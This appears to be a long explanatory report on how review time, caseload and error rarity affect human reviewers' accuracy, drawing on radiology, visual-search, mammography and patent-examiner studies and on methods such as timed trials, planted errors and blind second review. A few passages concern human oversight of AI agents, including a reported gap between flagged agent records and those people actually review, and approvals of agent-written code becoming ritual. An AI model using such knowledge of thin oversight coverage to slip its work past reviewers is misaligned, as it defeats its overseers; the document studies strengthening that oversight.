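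A reviewer who goes much faster than this is usually no longer reading. Brysbaert found no evidence that people can choose among several reading speeds, beyond switching between reading a text and scanning it. A reviewer can scan for something she already has in mind, such as a name or a sum, so the search formula describes scanning better than a word count does. While scanning, she is less likely to notice a problem she wasn't looking for.

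Reading is only part of a review, so an estimate should also include time for the other steps. The table does this for a hypothetical benefits file with 700 words of evidence and a scanned form in which any error takes 30 seconds to find on average.

| Step | Basis of the estimate | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Read the evidence | 700 words at 238 a minute | 176 |
| Search the scanned form | 95% chance of finding an error, τ = 30 seconds | 90 |
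| Compare with the rule | 120-word rule, read once | 30 |
| Write a reason | 40 words, typed at 40 a minute | 60 |
| Total | | 356 |

The total is almost six minutes, the time assumed earlier for the desk with ten reviewers. If the office requires a written reason only for a rejection, the least time an approval needs falls to about five minutes. The office should time each step on its own files and replace any assumed figures, especially the typing speed.

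This minimum can show that a review was too short, but not that it was long enough. It assumes that the reviewer understands everything on the first reading and never goes back to compare pages, and it allows no time to think about the rule after reading it. To avoid accusing fast readers of skipping the file, an office could calculate the minimum at 300 words a minute. The example would still take just over five minutes, because faster reading doesn't shorten the search or the typing.

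Reading speed is the wrong basis for estimating how long an image takes to review. A radiologist may see a displaced fracture at once and then need much longer to search the lungs for a small nodule, so the length of the referral is a poor guide to either time. Reading speed can also lead to an overestimate for text the reviewer knows well. Utah's drink-driving affidavits are nearly identical, and a judge who has seen hundreds of them may need to read only the parts the officer filled in. On a structured form, the reviewer may only have to compare two codes, as Cigna describes its PxDx process. In each of these cases, the office should count the items that can vary and time how long it takes to check them, because a claim that the material is familiar could otherwise excuse any speed.

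### Evidence from radiology

Other doctors often find out later what a radiologist missed, so the effect of speed is easier to study in radiology than in most other review work. The most direct test was a pilot study by Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues, which she discussed in *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015). They measured the normal reporting speed of five fully qualified radiologists. Each then reported on 12 randomly assigned CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at normal speed, and on 12 others of similar complexity at twice that speed.

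At normal speed the five made 6 major misses in 60 cases, or 10 percent. At double speed they made 16 in 60, or about 27 percent, and four of the five did worse. If the cases were independent, the data are compatible with an increase of about 3 to 30 percentage points. So there is good reason to think that halving the time increased major misses, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a case mix closer to the ordinary workload, and for more evidence on the effects of working at the faster rate for long periods.

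A much larger study looked at daily volume instead. For *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (2024), Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues examined more than 250,000 brain and spine scans that 16 specialists read at one American academic hospital between 2014 and 2020. The hospital's quality records contained 643 errors.

| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
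|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20–28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |
| 67–90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

(The last two rows come from a separate way of grouping the shifts and overlap with the third.)

The rate at 67–90 scans is 2.26 times the rate at 19 or fewer, based on the paper's own figures. That is an increase of 126 percent, not 226 percent as the paper states. A nine-hour shift allows at most 28 minutes per scan for 19 scans, and six to eight minutes per scan for 67 to 90. The lower rate above 90 scans is based on few shifts and probably doesn't mean that extreme workloads are safer.

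Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans a shift, but the evidence for that range is weaker than the evidence that reviewers do worse on busy shifts. They chose the cutoffs that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences, and the difference between shifts with 19 or fewer scans and those with 20–28 could easily be due to chance (P = .10). The analysis also didn't account for the length of shifts, which ranged from six to twelve hours, or measure how difficult the scans were. If scans on busy shifts tended to be simpler, as Ivanovic and colleagues think possible, the true effect of volume would be larger than it appears in the table.

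The hospital also found only some of its errors. Staff recorded mistakes that came to light when someone amended a report, and each radiologist on duty rechecked three randomly chosen scans. Other studies found major errors in 2 to 6 percent of radiology reports, roughly eight to twenty-five times the hospital's overall rate. Comparing shifts can still be valid if the hospital was equally likely to discover an error from any shift, but nobody checked whether this was so.

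Professional bodies have used this sort of evidence and their own experience to set working rates. In 2012, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists advised that a radiologist should read at most six CT or MRI scans an hour, an average of ten minutes each, and that no more than two of them should be complex. Its Japanese counterpart set the figure at four in 2022, an average of fifteen minutes each. An office doing similar work can use these rates as a starting point, as it can the workload limits for cervical smear slides.

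### Fast experts and hard cases

Managers who defend short reviews often say that their reviewers are experts and that the long reviews in the log are the difficult ones. A 2023 radiology study by Ivanovic and colleagues offers some support for this. They matched each scan that had an error with up to two error-free scans of the same type read by the same radiologist. Reports with errors had taken longer, an average of 16.3 minutes compared with 14.8, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*. They also came from busier shifts, with an average of 50 scans compared with 45.4.

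Longer times may accompany errors without causing them, so this finding isn't a reason for radiologists to hurry. The researchers measured time from the completion of the previous report (Medical Xpress, 2023), so a phone call or coffee break would lengthen the recorded time, and an interruption might itself cause an error. Difficult scans also take longer and are misread more often. Matching by type of scan doesn't remove that problem, because one brain MRI can be much harder than another. Radiology Business reported that longer times and higher volumes were associated with errors only on weekdays, perhaps because there were fewer weekend scans to analyse.

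Other comparisons of this kind have found no difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study in which CT reports with discrepancies took 25.8 minutes on average and those without took 25.0. For X-rays, the times were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. With only about 30 scans of each kind, the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that the radiologists Muroff and Berlin reviewed the wider dispute and found that many published studies had few participants and few images.

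All these logs are hard to interpret because the reviewers chose how long to spend. Suppose 90 percent of files are easy, and reviewers spend one minute on each and get 99 percent right. The other 10 percent are hard, and reviewers spend ten minutes on each and get 80 percent right. In the log, long reviews go wrong twenty times as often as short ones. If a new quota then holds every review to one minute, accuracy on the hard files might fall to 50 percent, but the log would show no relation between time and error because every review would take the same time.

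Laboratory results show that this problem is real. Heitz notes that under a single deadline, slow answers may be more accurate than fast ones, less accurate or equally accurate, depending on the task. Pressure to answer faster can still lower accuracy in all three cases. *Fast and slow errors*, which compares ways of analysing response times, makes the same point about a standard model of decisions. In that model, time and accuracy can be unrelated within one condition, and people will still make more mistakes when told to hurry.

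Comparing different people has a similar weakness. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, participants who took longer on average were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57. But slow people may differ from fast ones in other ways, such as how much they care about the result. An expert can be both faster and more accurate than a beginner because she knows where to look, so her curve has a smaller δ and a larger β. She can still lose accuracy when somebody cuts her time below what she normally uses. The radiologists in Sokolovskaya's study were all experts, and each had to work at twice their own normal speed.

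### Running a timed trial

An office can settle the question for its own reviews by assigning time limits to files at random. Hard files are then no more likely than easy ones to get eight minutes instead of one. Heitz says that three different limits can be enough to describe the curve, although many experiments use between five and eight. The limits should extend slightly beyond the range of times reviewers take without a limit. Reviewers also need some practice first, and each should work under the limits in random order, or improvement with experience may look like an effect of time.

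For the desk with ten reviewers, time limits of one, two, four and eight minutes would cover the range around the estimated six. The office picks 160 old files, of which 80 are known to be wrong, and has senior staff confirm every answer with no time limit. Four different reviewers see each file, one at each limit. When the time is up, the screen closes the file and the reviewer enters a verdict. That makes 640 reviews, or 64 per reviewer, which take each reviewer about four hours.

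With 80 wrong files at each limit, the trial would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 60 percent, but it would often miss a smaller fall. The office should also calculate the false override rate, since some people respond to pressure by rejecting more of everything. If it wants a curve for each reviewer, it needs many more cases. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* used 60 trials at each of six limits for every participant, which is impractical if each one takes four minutes rather than four seconds.

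Some reviewers will object that in their job the screen doesn't close after a fixed time. Drury and Forsman (1996), in *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search*, tested whether this matters. They had twelve practised people search computer displays, sometimes for a fixed time and sometimes until they had finished, and the two methods differed significantly in only one of fifteen comparisons. The result could be different for reviews that involve reasoning. Under a daily quota, reviewers can also save time on easy files and spend it on hard ones, which a fixed limit for each file prevents. To test the effect of this, the office can add a condition in which reviewers get two hours for thirty files and divide the time as they like. If they do much better than with four minutes for each file, fixed limits understate what they can achieve with an average of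 four minutes.

If the catch rate rises from 35 percent at one minute to 78 percent at four and stays about the same at eight, four minutes is a defensible minimum and the estimate of six minutes was too high. If the rate is already 80 percent at one minute, the managers are right that their experts are fast. If it stays near 40 percent at every time limit, more time won't help, and the office should look at the training, the rule or the evidence in the files.

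Reviewers will probably do better in the trial than on a live queue. Half of the trial files are wrong, so reviewers expect errors and look for them, whereas in ordinary work only 2 percent may be wrong. They also know that someone is checking, and four hours is too short to show how the pace affects them by the end of a week. An office that finds a four-minute minimum in the trial should therefore allow more than four minutes in practice, and should repeat the trial when the files or the software change.

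## Testing whether a reviewer's verdict still carries information

A verdict carries information if knowing it changes the odds that the output is wrong. For a review to help, the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects (her catch rate, d) must be higher than the share of correct outputs she rejects (her false override rate, f). If the two rates are equal, her verdicts are no more informative than rejecting files at random. Short review times can make this likely, but confirming it requires comparing her verdicts with the right answers.

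### What an approval is worth

Let p be the error base rate. A share p(1−d) of all files is wrong and gets approved, and a share (1−p)(1−f) is correct and gets approved. The chance that an approved file is wrong is therefore

p(1−d) / [p(1−d) + (1−p)(1−f)]

The table applies this to 1,000 files, of which 50 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong files approved | Share of approved files that are wrong |
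|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50 | 5.0% |
| Careful | 80% | 5% | 10 | 1.1% |
| Hurried | 10% | 1% | 45 | 4.6% |

The hurried reviewer's approval means almost nothing, since a file she has approved is nearly as likely to be wrong as one that nobody has seen. Her rejections are more useful because a third of the files she rejects are wrong (5 of about 15), compared with one in twenty in the whole queue. A manager who rechecks only the rejected files could easily conclude that she has good judgment, even though she approves 45 of the 50 wrong files.

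*Mutual information*, a measure from information theory, expresses the worth of the verdicts as one number. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Before anyone reviews a file, the uncertainty about whether it is wrong is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

At a base rate of 5 percent this is 0.29 bits, far below 1, because anyone who always guesses "correct" will be right 19 times out of 20. Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that the verdict removes on average. The careful reviewer's verdict removes about 0.12 bits, or about 40 percent of the total, and the hurried reviewer's removes about 0.009 bits, or 3 percent.

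The measure is zero exactly when d equals f. An office should report it alongside the two rates, because it doesn't account for the cost of each kind of mistake and gives the highest score to a reviewer who gets every file wrong. A value above zero is also a very low standard, which the hurried reviewer meets.

### Errors that nobody counts

If V files arrive in a day, a share p of them contain an error, and reviewers catch a share d of those errors, then reviewers catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1−d). Naito points out that institutions observe and respond to only the errors they catch. The difference between caught and missed errors matters most when volume grows and the catch rate falls at the same time.

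We return to the desk with ten reviewers and 70 hours of review a day. We assume they spread their time evenly, 5 percent of files are wrong, and their accuracy follows the invented speed-accuracy curve used earlier.

| Files per day | Seconds per file | Capacity ratio (six minutes needed) | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 504 | 0.7 | 83% | 21 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 252 | 1.4 | 81% | 41 | 9 |
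| 2,000 | 126 | 2.9 | 67% | 67 | 33 |
| 4,000 | 63 | 5.7 | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| 8,000 | 32 | 11.4 | 6% | 25 | 375 |
| 20,000 | 13 | 28.6 | 2% | 20 | 980 |

The desk catches about 20 errors a day at both 500 and 20,000 files, but the number it misses rises from 4 to 980. At some volumes in between, it catches more than three times as many errors, which a manager could report as a success. Complaints and repairs may reveal some of the missed errors, but often only months later.

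### How many cases per reviewer

The right number of cases per reviewer depends on the kind of work, because a person can compare two codes in about a second but may need ten minutes for a CT scan. Within one kind of work, it also depends on how quickly accuracy improves with time spent on each case, how many cases contain errors and how much harm a missed error does.

A high ratio of cases to people can also reflect low coverage rather than rushed review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitoring software at the AI company Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. Nearly all the flagged records go without human review, but reviewers could still spend an hour on each of the 50. The ratio doesn't measure how well they judge the records they read.

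An office can use its accuracy curve to work out how many files it can review a day. It chooses the lowest catch rate it can accept, reads off the time needed per file, and divides the total reviewer time available by that figure. On the curve used in the table, a catch rate of 75 percent takes about 164 seconds per file, so the office can handle roughly 1,500 files a day, or 150 per reviewer. If the office instead limits missed errors to ten a day, the maximum is just over 1,000 files. If the base rate of errors then doubles to 10 percent, the maximum falls to about 580.

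The desk in the example does almost as well at a capacity ratio of 1.4 as at 0.7 because the six-minute estimate was generous. A ratio above 1 is a reason to test the verdicts, but it doesn't by itself show that they have become worthless.

### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) claim in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that such a point of collapse exists. They describe software teams in which AI agents write code changes and a person must approve each one. G is the rate at which decisions arrive, and H is the rate at which the reviewer can properly check them. H is the available time divided by the time one check needs, so G/H is the same as the capacity ratio. They argue that once G/H passes some threshold τ, approval stops working as a decision and becomes a ritual based on signals such as passed automatic tests. They call this "a phase transition in the decision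 regime, not a gradual loss of quality".

Romanchuk and Bondar support the claim with argument, not measurements. They describe their examples as schematic and say the claim holds whether or not anyone calibrates τ. Part of the argument is sound. If understanding a change takes some minimum time, and each change needs its own signature, then volume can always grow until a fixed staff has less than that minimum per change. It is then hard to say that the person who signed is responsible in any meaningful sense.

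But the sharp break comes largely from their definition, which counts a check only if the reviewer understands what she is approving. A reviewer who doesn't understand a file can still notice that a page is blank. The catch rate in the table falls steeply but smoothly, and reaches chance only at 12,600 files a day, when each file gets 20 seconds and the capacity ratio is 18. It reaches chance there because the formula assumes that reviewers see nothing useful in the first 20 seconds, which may not be true of real files.

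Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly. If the ten read 1,000 files properly and approve the rest unopened, they catch about 41 errors a day at any volume above 1,000. At 20,000 files, this is twice as many as they would catch by glancing at every file. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, the 19,000 unopened files have no real reviewer, but the desk as a whole still catches errors.

The available measurements suggest that review gets worse gradually as less time or effort goes into each decision. In the American hospital study of brain and spine scans, the recorded error rate rose in steps as shifts got busier. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that checked AI-written drafts, some containing one planted wrong figure. The model caught none of the errors when it could look up no figures, 32 percent with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. Each result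 comes from only 25 faulty drafts, and the experiment did not test people, but it shows that a checker can still catch some errors with a small fraction of the effort needed for a full review.

A sudden fall is still possible if reviewers change how they work, for instance by approving files in batches instead of opening them. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample of actions will catch more errors than having a person approve every one. An experiment would refute this prediction if the catch rate for individual approvals held steady as volume rose, but Ghanem doesn't report one.

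### Rare errors

A reviewer can miss errors because they are rare, even when she has as much time as she wants. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that after a long run of correctly answering "nothing there", people stop searching sooner, often before they find the target.

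Fleck and Mitroff (2007) gave the main reply in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They suspected that people often saw the tool but had already pressed the usual key. In a similar search, they gave half of 20 young adults a key for correcting the previous answer. When 2 percent of pictures contained a tool, people without the key missed 31 percent of the tools and people with it missed 10 percent. The second group had missed 27 percent before corrections, so most of its misses were mistaken keypresses. A review screen should therefore let a reviewer undo her last approval, especially if the next file opens as soon as she clicks.

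People in that experiment answered in under three seconds on average, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the same slips explained errors in radiology, where readers take much longer. In later experiments with harder searches, such as X-ray images of luggage, the effect persisted when researchers tried to remove hasty answers. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists further cases, including road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

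The best evidence from real work is a hospital study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into a breast-screening service. The 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The settings differed in more than how common cancer was, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation probably doesn't explain the result, because it should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

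When errors are rare, people may become less willing to call something an error without becoming worse at distinguishing errors from correct cases. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without the correction key, misses rose from 10 to 31 percent while false alarms fell from 0.7 to 0.06 percent, and d′, which measures how well someone distinguishes the two kinds of case, comes to about 3.7 both times. In the mammogram study, d′ falls from 1.8 in the laboratory to 1.4 in the clinic. That might reflect a real loss of accuracy, but the difference in false alarms was small enough to be chance. Wandering attention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and concluded that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

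Mitroff and Biggs found a much larger effect in data from a game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A review desk with a 5 percent base rate may therefore do well on a familiar error, such as a missing signature, but badly on a forged document that turns up once a year.

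Even if reviewers miss a larger share of a better machine's mistakes, fewer may get through in total, so these findings are no reason to prefer a less accurate machine. At the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, people checking 1,000 pictures would miss 35 tools when half the pictures contain one, but only 3 when 1 percent do. However, a catch rate measured before the machine improved may be too high afterward, and giving reviewers more time may not bring their catch rate back up. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that the effect persisted when earlier researchers made people wait before answering.

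When the boundary of a category is vague, people can widen it as clear examples become rare, and so start rejecting cases they would once have approved. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts this with the tendency to miss rare targets. A moderator deciding whether a post is "aggressive" may be more prone to widening the category than a clerk looking for a wrong date.

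### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Most offices know how often their reviewers reject a case, and it is tempting to treat a very low figure as proof of rubber-stamping. The override rate is

pd + (1−p)f

so it depends on the machine as much as on the reviewer. The hurried reviewer, with a base rate of 5 percent, rejects 1.45 percent of files. An excellent reviewer who catches 95 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 0.5 percent of correct files will also reject 1.45 percent if the base rate is 1 percent. Per 1,000 files, the hurried reviewer misses 45 errors and the excellent one misses half an error on average. The 98 percent of warrants that Utah's judges eventually approved could likewise come from careful police officers or from careless judges.

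An override rate that matches the machine's error rate doesn't show that a reviewer is checking the files. A reviewer who rejects every twentieth file without opening it will match a 5 percent error rate, but her verdicts will carry no information about which files the machine got wrong.

The override rate becomes useful when the office has separately measured p, the base rate of errors. Each error a reviewer catches is a file she rejects, so her catch rate is at most the override rate divided by p. The hurried reviewer therefore catches at most 29 percent of errors, which is enough to show that the review is weak. Ghanem goes further and holds that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. Whether that follows depends on how many files the reviewer has seen and how often the machine is wrong. If 5 percent of files are wrong and she catches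 80 percent of errors, she has less than a 2 percent chance of going 100 files without a rejection. If only one file in a thousand is wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 90 percent chance of rejecting none of the 100.

### Planting errors

Seeding errors is the most direct way to measure the catch rate, and the mammogram study is a good model. Evans and colleagues used only cases with a confirmed answer, gave them invented names and record numbers, and blocked the results from becoming official. Each case looked like any other until a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report, when the system displayed a notice that it was a test. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case beforehand. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and they marked where they saw a lesion, which helps an assessor distinguish a true catch from a lucky rejection.

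The planted cases have to be few enough that errors stay about as rare as they normally are. In the hospital, the planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 percent, which the researchers thought too small a change to affect the result. A test that gave reviewers a special batch full of errors would have measured the laboratory's catch rate of 88 percent instead of the clinic's 70 percent. A desk that reviews 500 files a day, 25 of them with real errors, can add one planted error a day with hardly any effect on the share of files with errors, and will have 100 results after 20 working weeks.

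With n planted errors, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is roughly

±1.96 × √(d(1−d)/n)

If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 percent, a margin of 10 points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes nearly 400 planted errors. If the office runs one round of 100 before a change in workload and another after, it can't reliably detect a difference of less than about 14 points. Individual scores are much less certain. If ten reviewers share the 100 errors, the margin for someone who catches 5 of her 10 is about 31 points, so the office should be slow to discipline anyone over such a score.

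The office also needs the false override rate, which is the share of correct files that reviewers mistakenly reject. Planting correct files is a slow way to measure a rate near 1 percent. The office can measure it more easily by having senior staff re-examine the real rejections, then dividing the number of mistaken rejections by the number of correct files in the queue.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in the messages, and were about as likely to miss an omission as an incorrect statement.

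Planting errors can also change the reviewers' behaviour. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of displays. The students found more of the ordinary targets when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, whether these were scattered through the task or grouped in the middle. In another experiment, which used two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for the kind that was planted more often. Many airports similarly project images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real bags to train screeners and monitor their work.

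This side effect is welcome if an office wants better reviews, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of common targets raised false alarms in an earlier experiment. The side effect also biases measurements of how many errors reviewers catch. If all the planted files have wrong dates, reviewers will learn to check dates, and the measured catch rate will overstate how well they find other errors. The office should plant several kinds of error, change them regularly, and preferably copy mistakes the machine has made.

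### A blind second review

A second reviewer can check a random sample of files without seeing the first verdict or, ideally, the machine's proposed answer. A senior colleague then settles the disagreements. This finds errors the machine actually made, which planted errors may not resemble, but it takes more work. If the machine gets 5 percent of files wrong, the office has to review 2,000 files to see about 100 real errors.

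A smaller sample can still show how many errors get through. Among 500 approved files, the careful reviewer would leave about 5 or 6 wrong ones and the hurried reviewer about 23. A second reviewer who spends six minutes on each file would need 50 hours to recheck all 500. If that reviewer also misses a fifth of the errors, the expected counts fall to about 4 and 18, which are still easy to tell apart.

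The overlap between two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose both review the same 1,000 files. The first correctly rejects 12, the second correctly rejects 30, and 9 files are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 9 of the 30 errors the second found, which suggests a catch rate of 30 percent, with a margin of about 16 points. The estimated total is 12 × 30 / 9 = 40 errors. Together they found 33, so both missed an estimated 7.

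This calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. *Errors in visual search* found that this is nearly true of clearly visible targets, which people miss almost at random. People are more likely to miss the same target repeatedly when it is harder to see. An error that is hard for everyone to spot will tend to escape both reviewers, so the true catch rate is probably lower than the estimate and the number of missed errors higher.

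A second review may improve error detection at least as much as planting errors does. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each mammogram. The two methods work best together for measuring how often reviewers miss errors. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently of it. If reviewers miss 20 percent of the planted errors but 40 percent of the machine's own, the ratio is 2, and a test using only planted errors would greatly understate how many of the machine's errors get through. This can easily happen when reviewers see the machine's answer first, because a plausible explanation for a wrong answer may persuade them.

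## Does less time change decisions? The evidence from patent examiners

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) allots each examiner a number of hours per application and reduces it with every promotion, while the mix of applications she receives stays much the same. This creates something close to an experiment, though the USPTO didn't intend one, because researchers can compare the same examiner's decisions before and after each cut in time.

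### How the office allots hours

An examiner decides whether an invention qualifies for a patent, mainly by checking that it is new and would not have been obvious to someone working in the field. She reads the application, searches older patents and scientific papers (the *prior art*), and writes to the applicant to accept or reject each claim. The applicant usually amends the claims or disputes the rejection, and the examiner then decides again. This can go on for years, but the examiner spends an average of 19 hours working on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman (2014), *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*.

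The allotment depends on the technology and on the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale. Each promotion cuts it by 10 to 15 percent, because the office expects senior examiners to work faster. The office enforces the hours through credits called *counts*. An examiner earns 1.25 counts for her first written decision on an application and at most 0.5 for each later step, according to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality*, a 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The hours she works and the hours allotted per application determine how many counts she needs, so the allotment acts as a caseload quota.

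Two other features make the system useful for research. The supervisor of a unit of eight to fifteen examiners who cover the same technology assigns applications at random or for reasons that have little to do with an application's merit, such as an examiner's backlog. The law also presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't set out a ground for rejection must grant it. Examiners who run out of time can therefore be expected to grant more patents.

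### Grants rise as hours fall

Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications that about 9,000 examiners had finished by July 2012. The examiners granted 68 percent. The analysis compared each examiner with herself at other grades, a method called *examiner fixed effects*. Without this step, the results could simply show that lenient examiners win more promotions.

| Grade | Hours for a simple tool | Hours for an AI invention | Grant rate compared with grade 7 | Same, adjusted for years of service |
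|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +2.8 points | +1.2 points |
| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| 13, may sign first decisions | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

Between grades 7 and 14, the hours examiners get per application fall by about half and the grant rate rises by 19 percentage points, or by 11 after adjusting for years of service. Among the few examiners tracked from grade 7 to grade 14, it rises by 9 points. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points if every examiner got as much time as those at grade 7.

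The examiners' work also changed. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes especially long. For a pencil with an eraser on the end, the examiner may find one document showing a pencil and another showing an eraser, and must then argue that joining them was obvious. Obviousness made up 45 percent of the grounds for rejection on average, and this share was 4.4 percentage points lower at grade 14 than at grade 7. Granted patents list the prior art that the examiner and the applicant each found. The examiner's share of that list, a rough measure of how hard the examiner searched, fell by 4 percentage points from an average of 55 percent.

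These figures relate decisions to the hours the office allots, but examiners sometimes work longer. In all six groups GAO interviewed, examiners said they or their colleagues worked unpaid hours or used paid leave to meet their goals. If examiners made up part of each cut this way during the study period, they lost less time than the table suggests, and each hour they actually lost had a larger effect.

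A higher grant rate doesn't prove that decisions got worse, since hurried examiners may also wrongly reject fewer good applications. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average, and they look for signs that the additional patents were poor. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force, and they were 22 percentage points less likely to pay at the four-year mark if a grade 14 examiner had granted the patent than if a grade 7 examiner had. The average renewal rate was 89 percent. Citations by later patents were less clear evidence, since they rose in the middle grades and then fell back to about the starting level. Both measures reflect a patent's value more than its legal validity, because a worthless invention can still be new.

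### Experience, authority and assignment

Promoted examiners have less time per application, but they have usually served longer too, and earlier research comparing different examiners at one time had found that those with more years of service granted more patents. When Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners over time, grant rates rose by about 8 percentage points after the first two years of service, held steady for a few years and then fell, returning to their starting level after 14 years. Examiners also eventually became stricter within a grade. After nine or more years at grade 14, their grant rates were about 7 percentage points lower than when they reached it. Experience therefore can't easily explain why grant rates jump at each promotion.

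The office also supervises senior examiners less. It lets examiners sign their own first decisions partway through grade 13, and all their decisions at grade 14, so some might grant more patents because nobody checks their work. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions that brought no new signing authority. Supervisors may have relaxed informally at those promotions, but to explain the pattern within grades, they would have had to tighten their checks again year after year. If examiners were slacking because nobody checked their work, they would probably also have made fewer rejections of every kind. Yet rejections for claiming something the law doesn't allow anyone to patent, which require no search, did not fall. I find the time explanation more convincing, although these data can't rule out a mixture of both.

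Examiners might also have been given easier applications as they were promoted. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at the share of applications that came from large organisations, because examiners can't influence that share. It was 4.5 percentage points higher at grade 12 than at grade 7 but stayed level from grade 12 up. Junior and senior examiners may therefore have been assigned slightly different applications, so comparisons among the higher grades are more reliable. Among examiners who rose from grade 11 or below to grade 14, the grant rate was 13 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 11, while the time they were given per application fell by a third.

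### Were the extra patents invalid?

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, tested the quality of the decisions more directly by comparing them with the European Patent Office's. They took American patents on approved drugs whose owners had also applied in Europe, and counted a patent as probably valid if the European office had granted its counterpart. That office applies similar standards, spends more resources on each application and has examiners work in teams. Its decisions can be wrong, but they don't depend on the American examiner's grade.

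The study separates patents on a drug's active ingredient from *secondary* patents, which cover features such as a slow-release capsule. An examiner can search for a chemical structure quickly, and the rules for judging a new one are fairly clear. Deciding whether a slow-release version of a known drug is obvious takes a wider search and more judgment. Time pressure should therefore harm the review of secondary patents more.

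The European office had granted 84 percent of the secondary patents and 92 percent of the patents on active ingredients. The share of an examiner's secondary patents that passed this test was 8.7 percentage points lower in the year after a promotion than in the year before. By quarter, the share fell by more than 10 points, stayed low for about six months, and returned to its old level within a year. Only 16 percent of secondary patents failed the test overall, so a 10-point drop means that far more of an examiner's approvals were probably wrong. For active ingredients, the estimated change was close to zero.

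One would expect that contrast if time were the cause, but it is based on 624 active-ingredient patents and 2,678 secondary ones. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance (p = 0.2), so the study can't show that active-ingredient reviews were unaffected.

The recovery is harder to interpret because examiners did not get their hours back. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners improve steadily with experience and that each promotion sets them back, in which case the same examiners would have done even better with their old hours. After adjustment for experience, a gap of about 10 points remains between grades 11 and 14, where the allotment falls from nearly 25 hours to under 18. Frakes and Wasserman also consider the possibility that examiners slack off for a few months after a promotion. If a manager cuts review time, a test in the first six months may therefore overstate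 the lasting damage, and a test after a year may miss damage hidden by growing experience.

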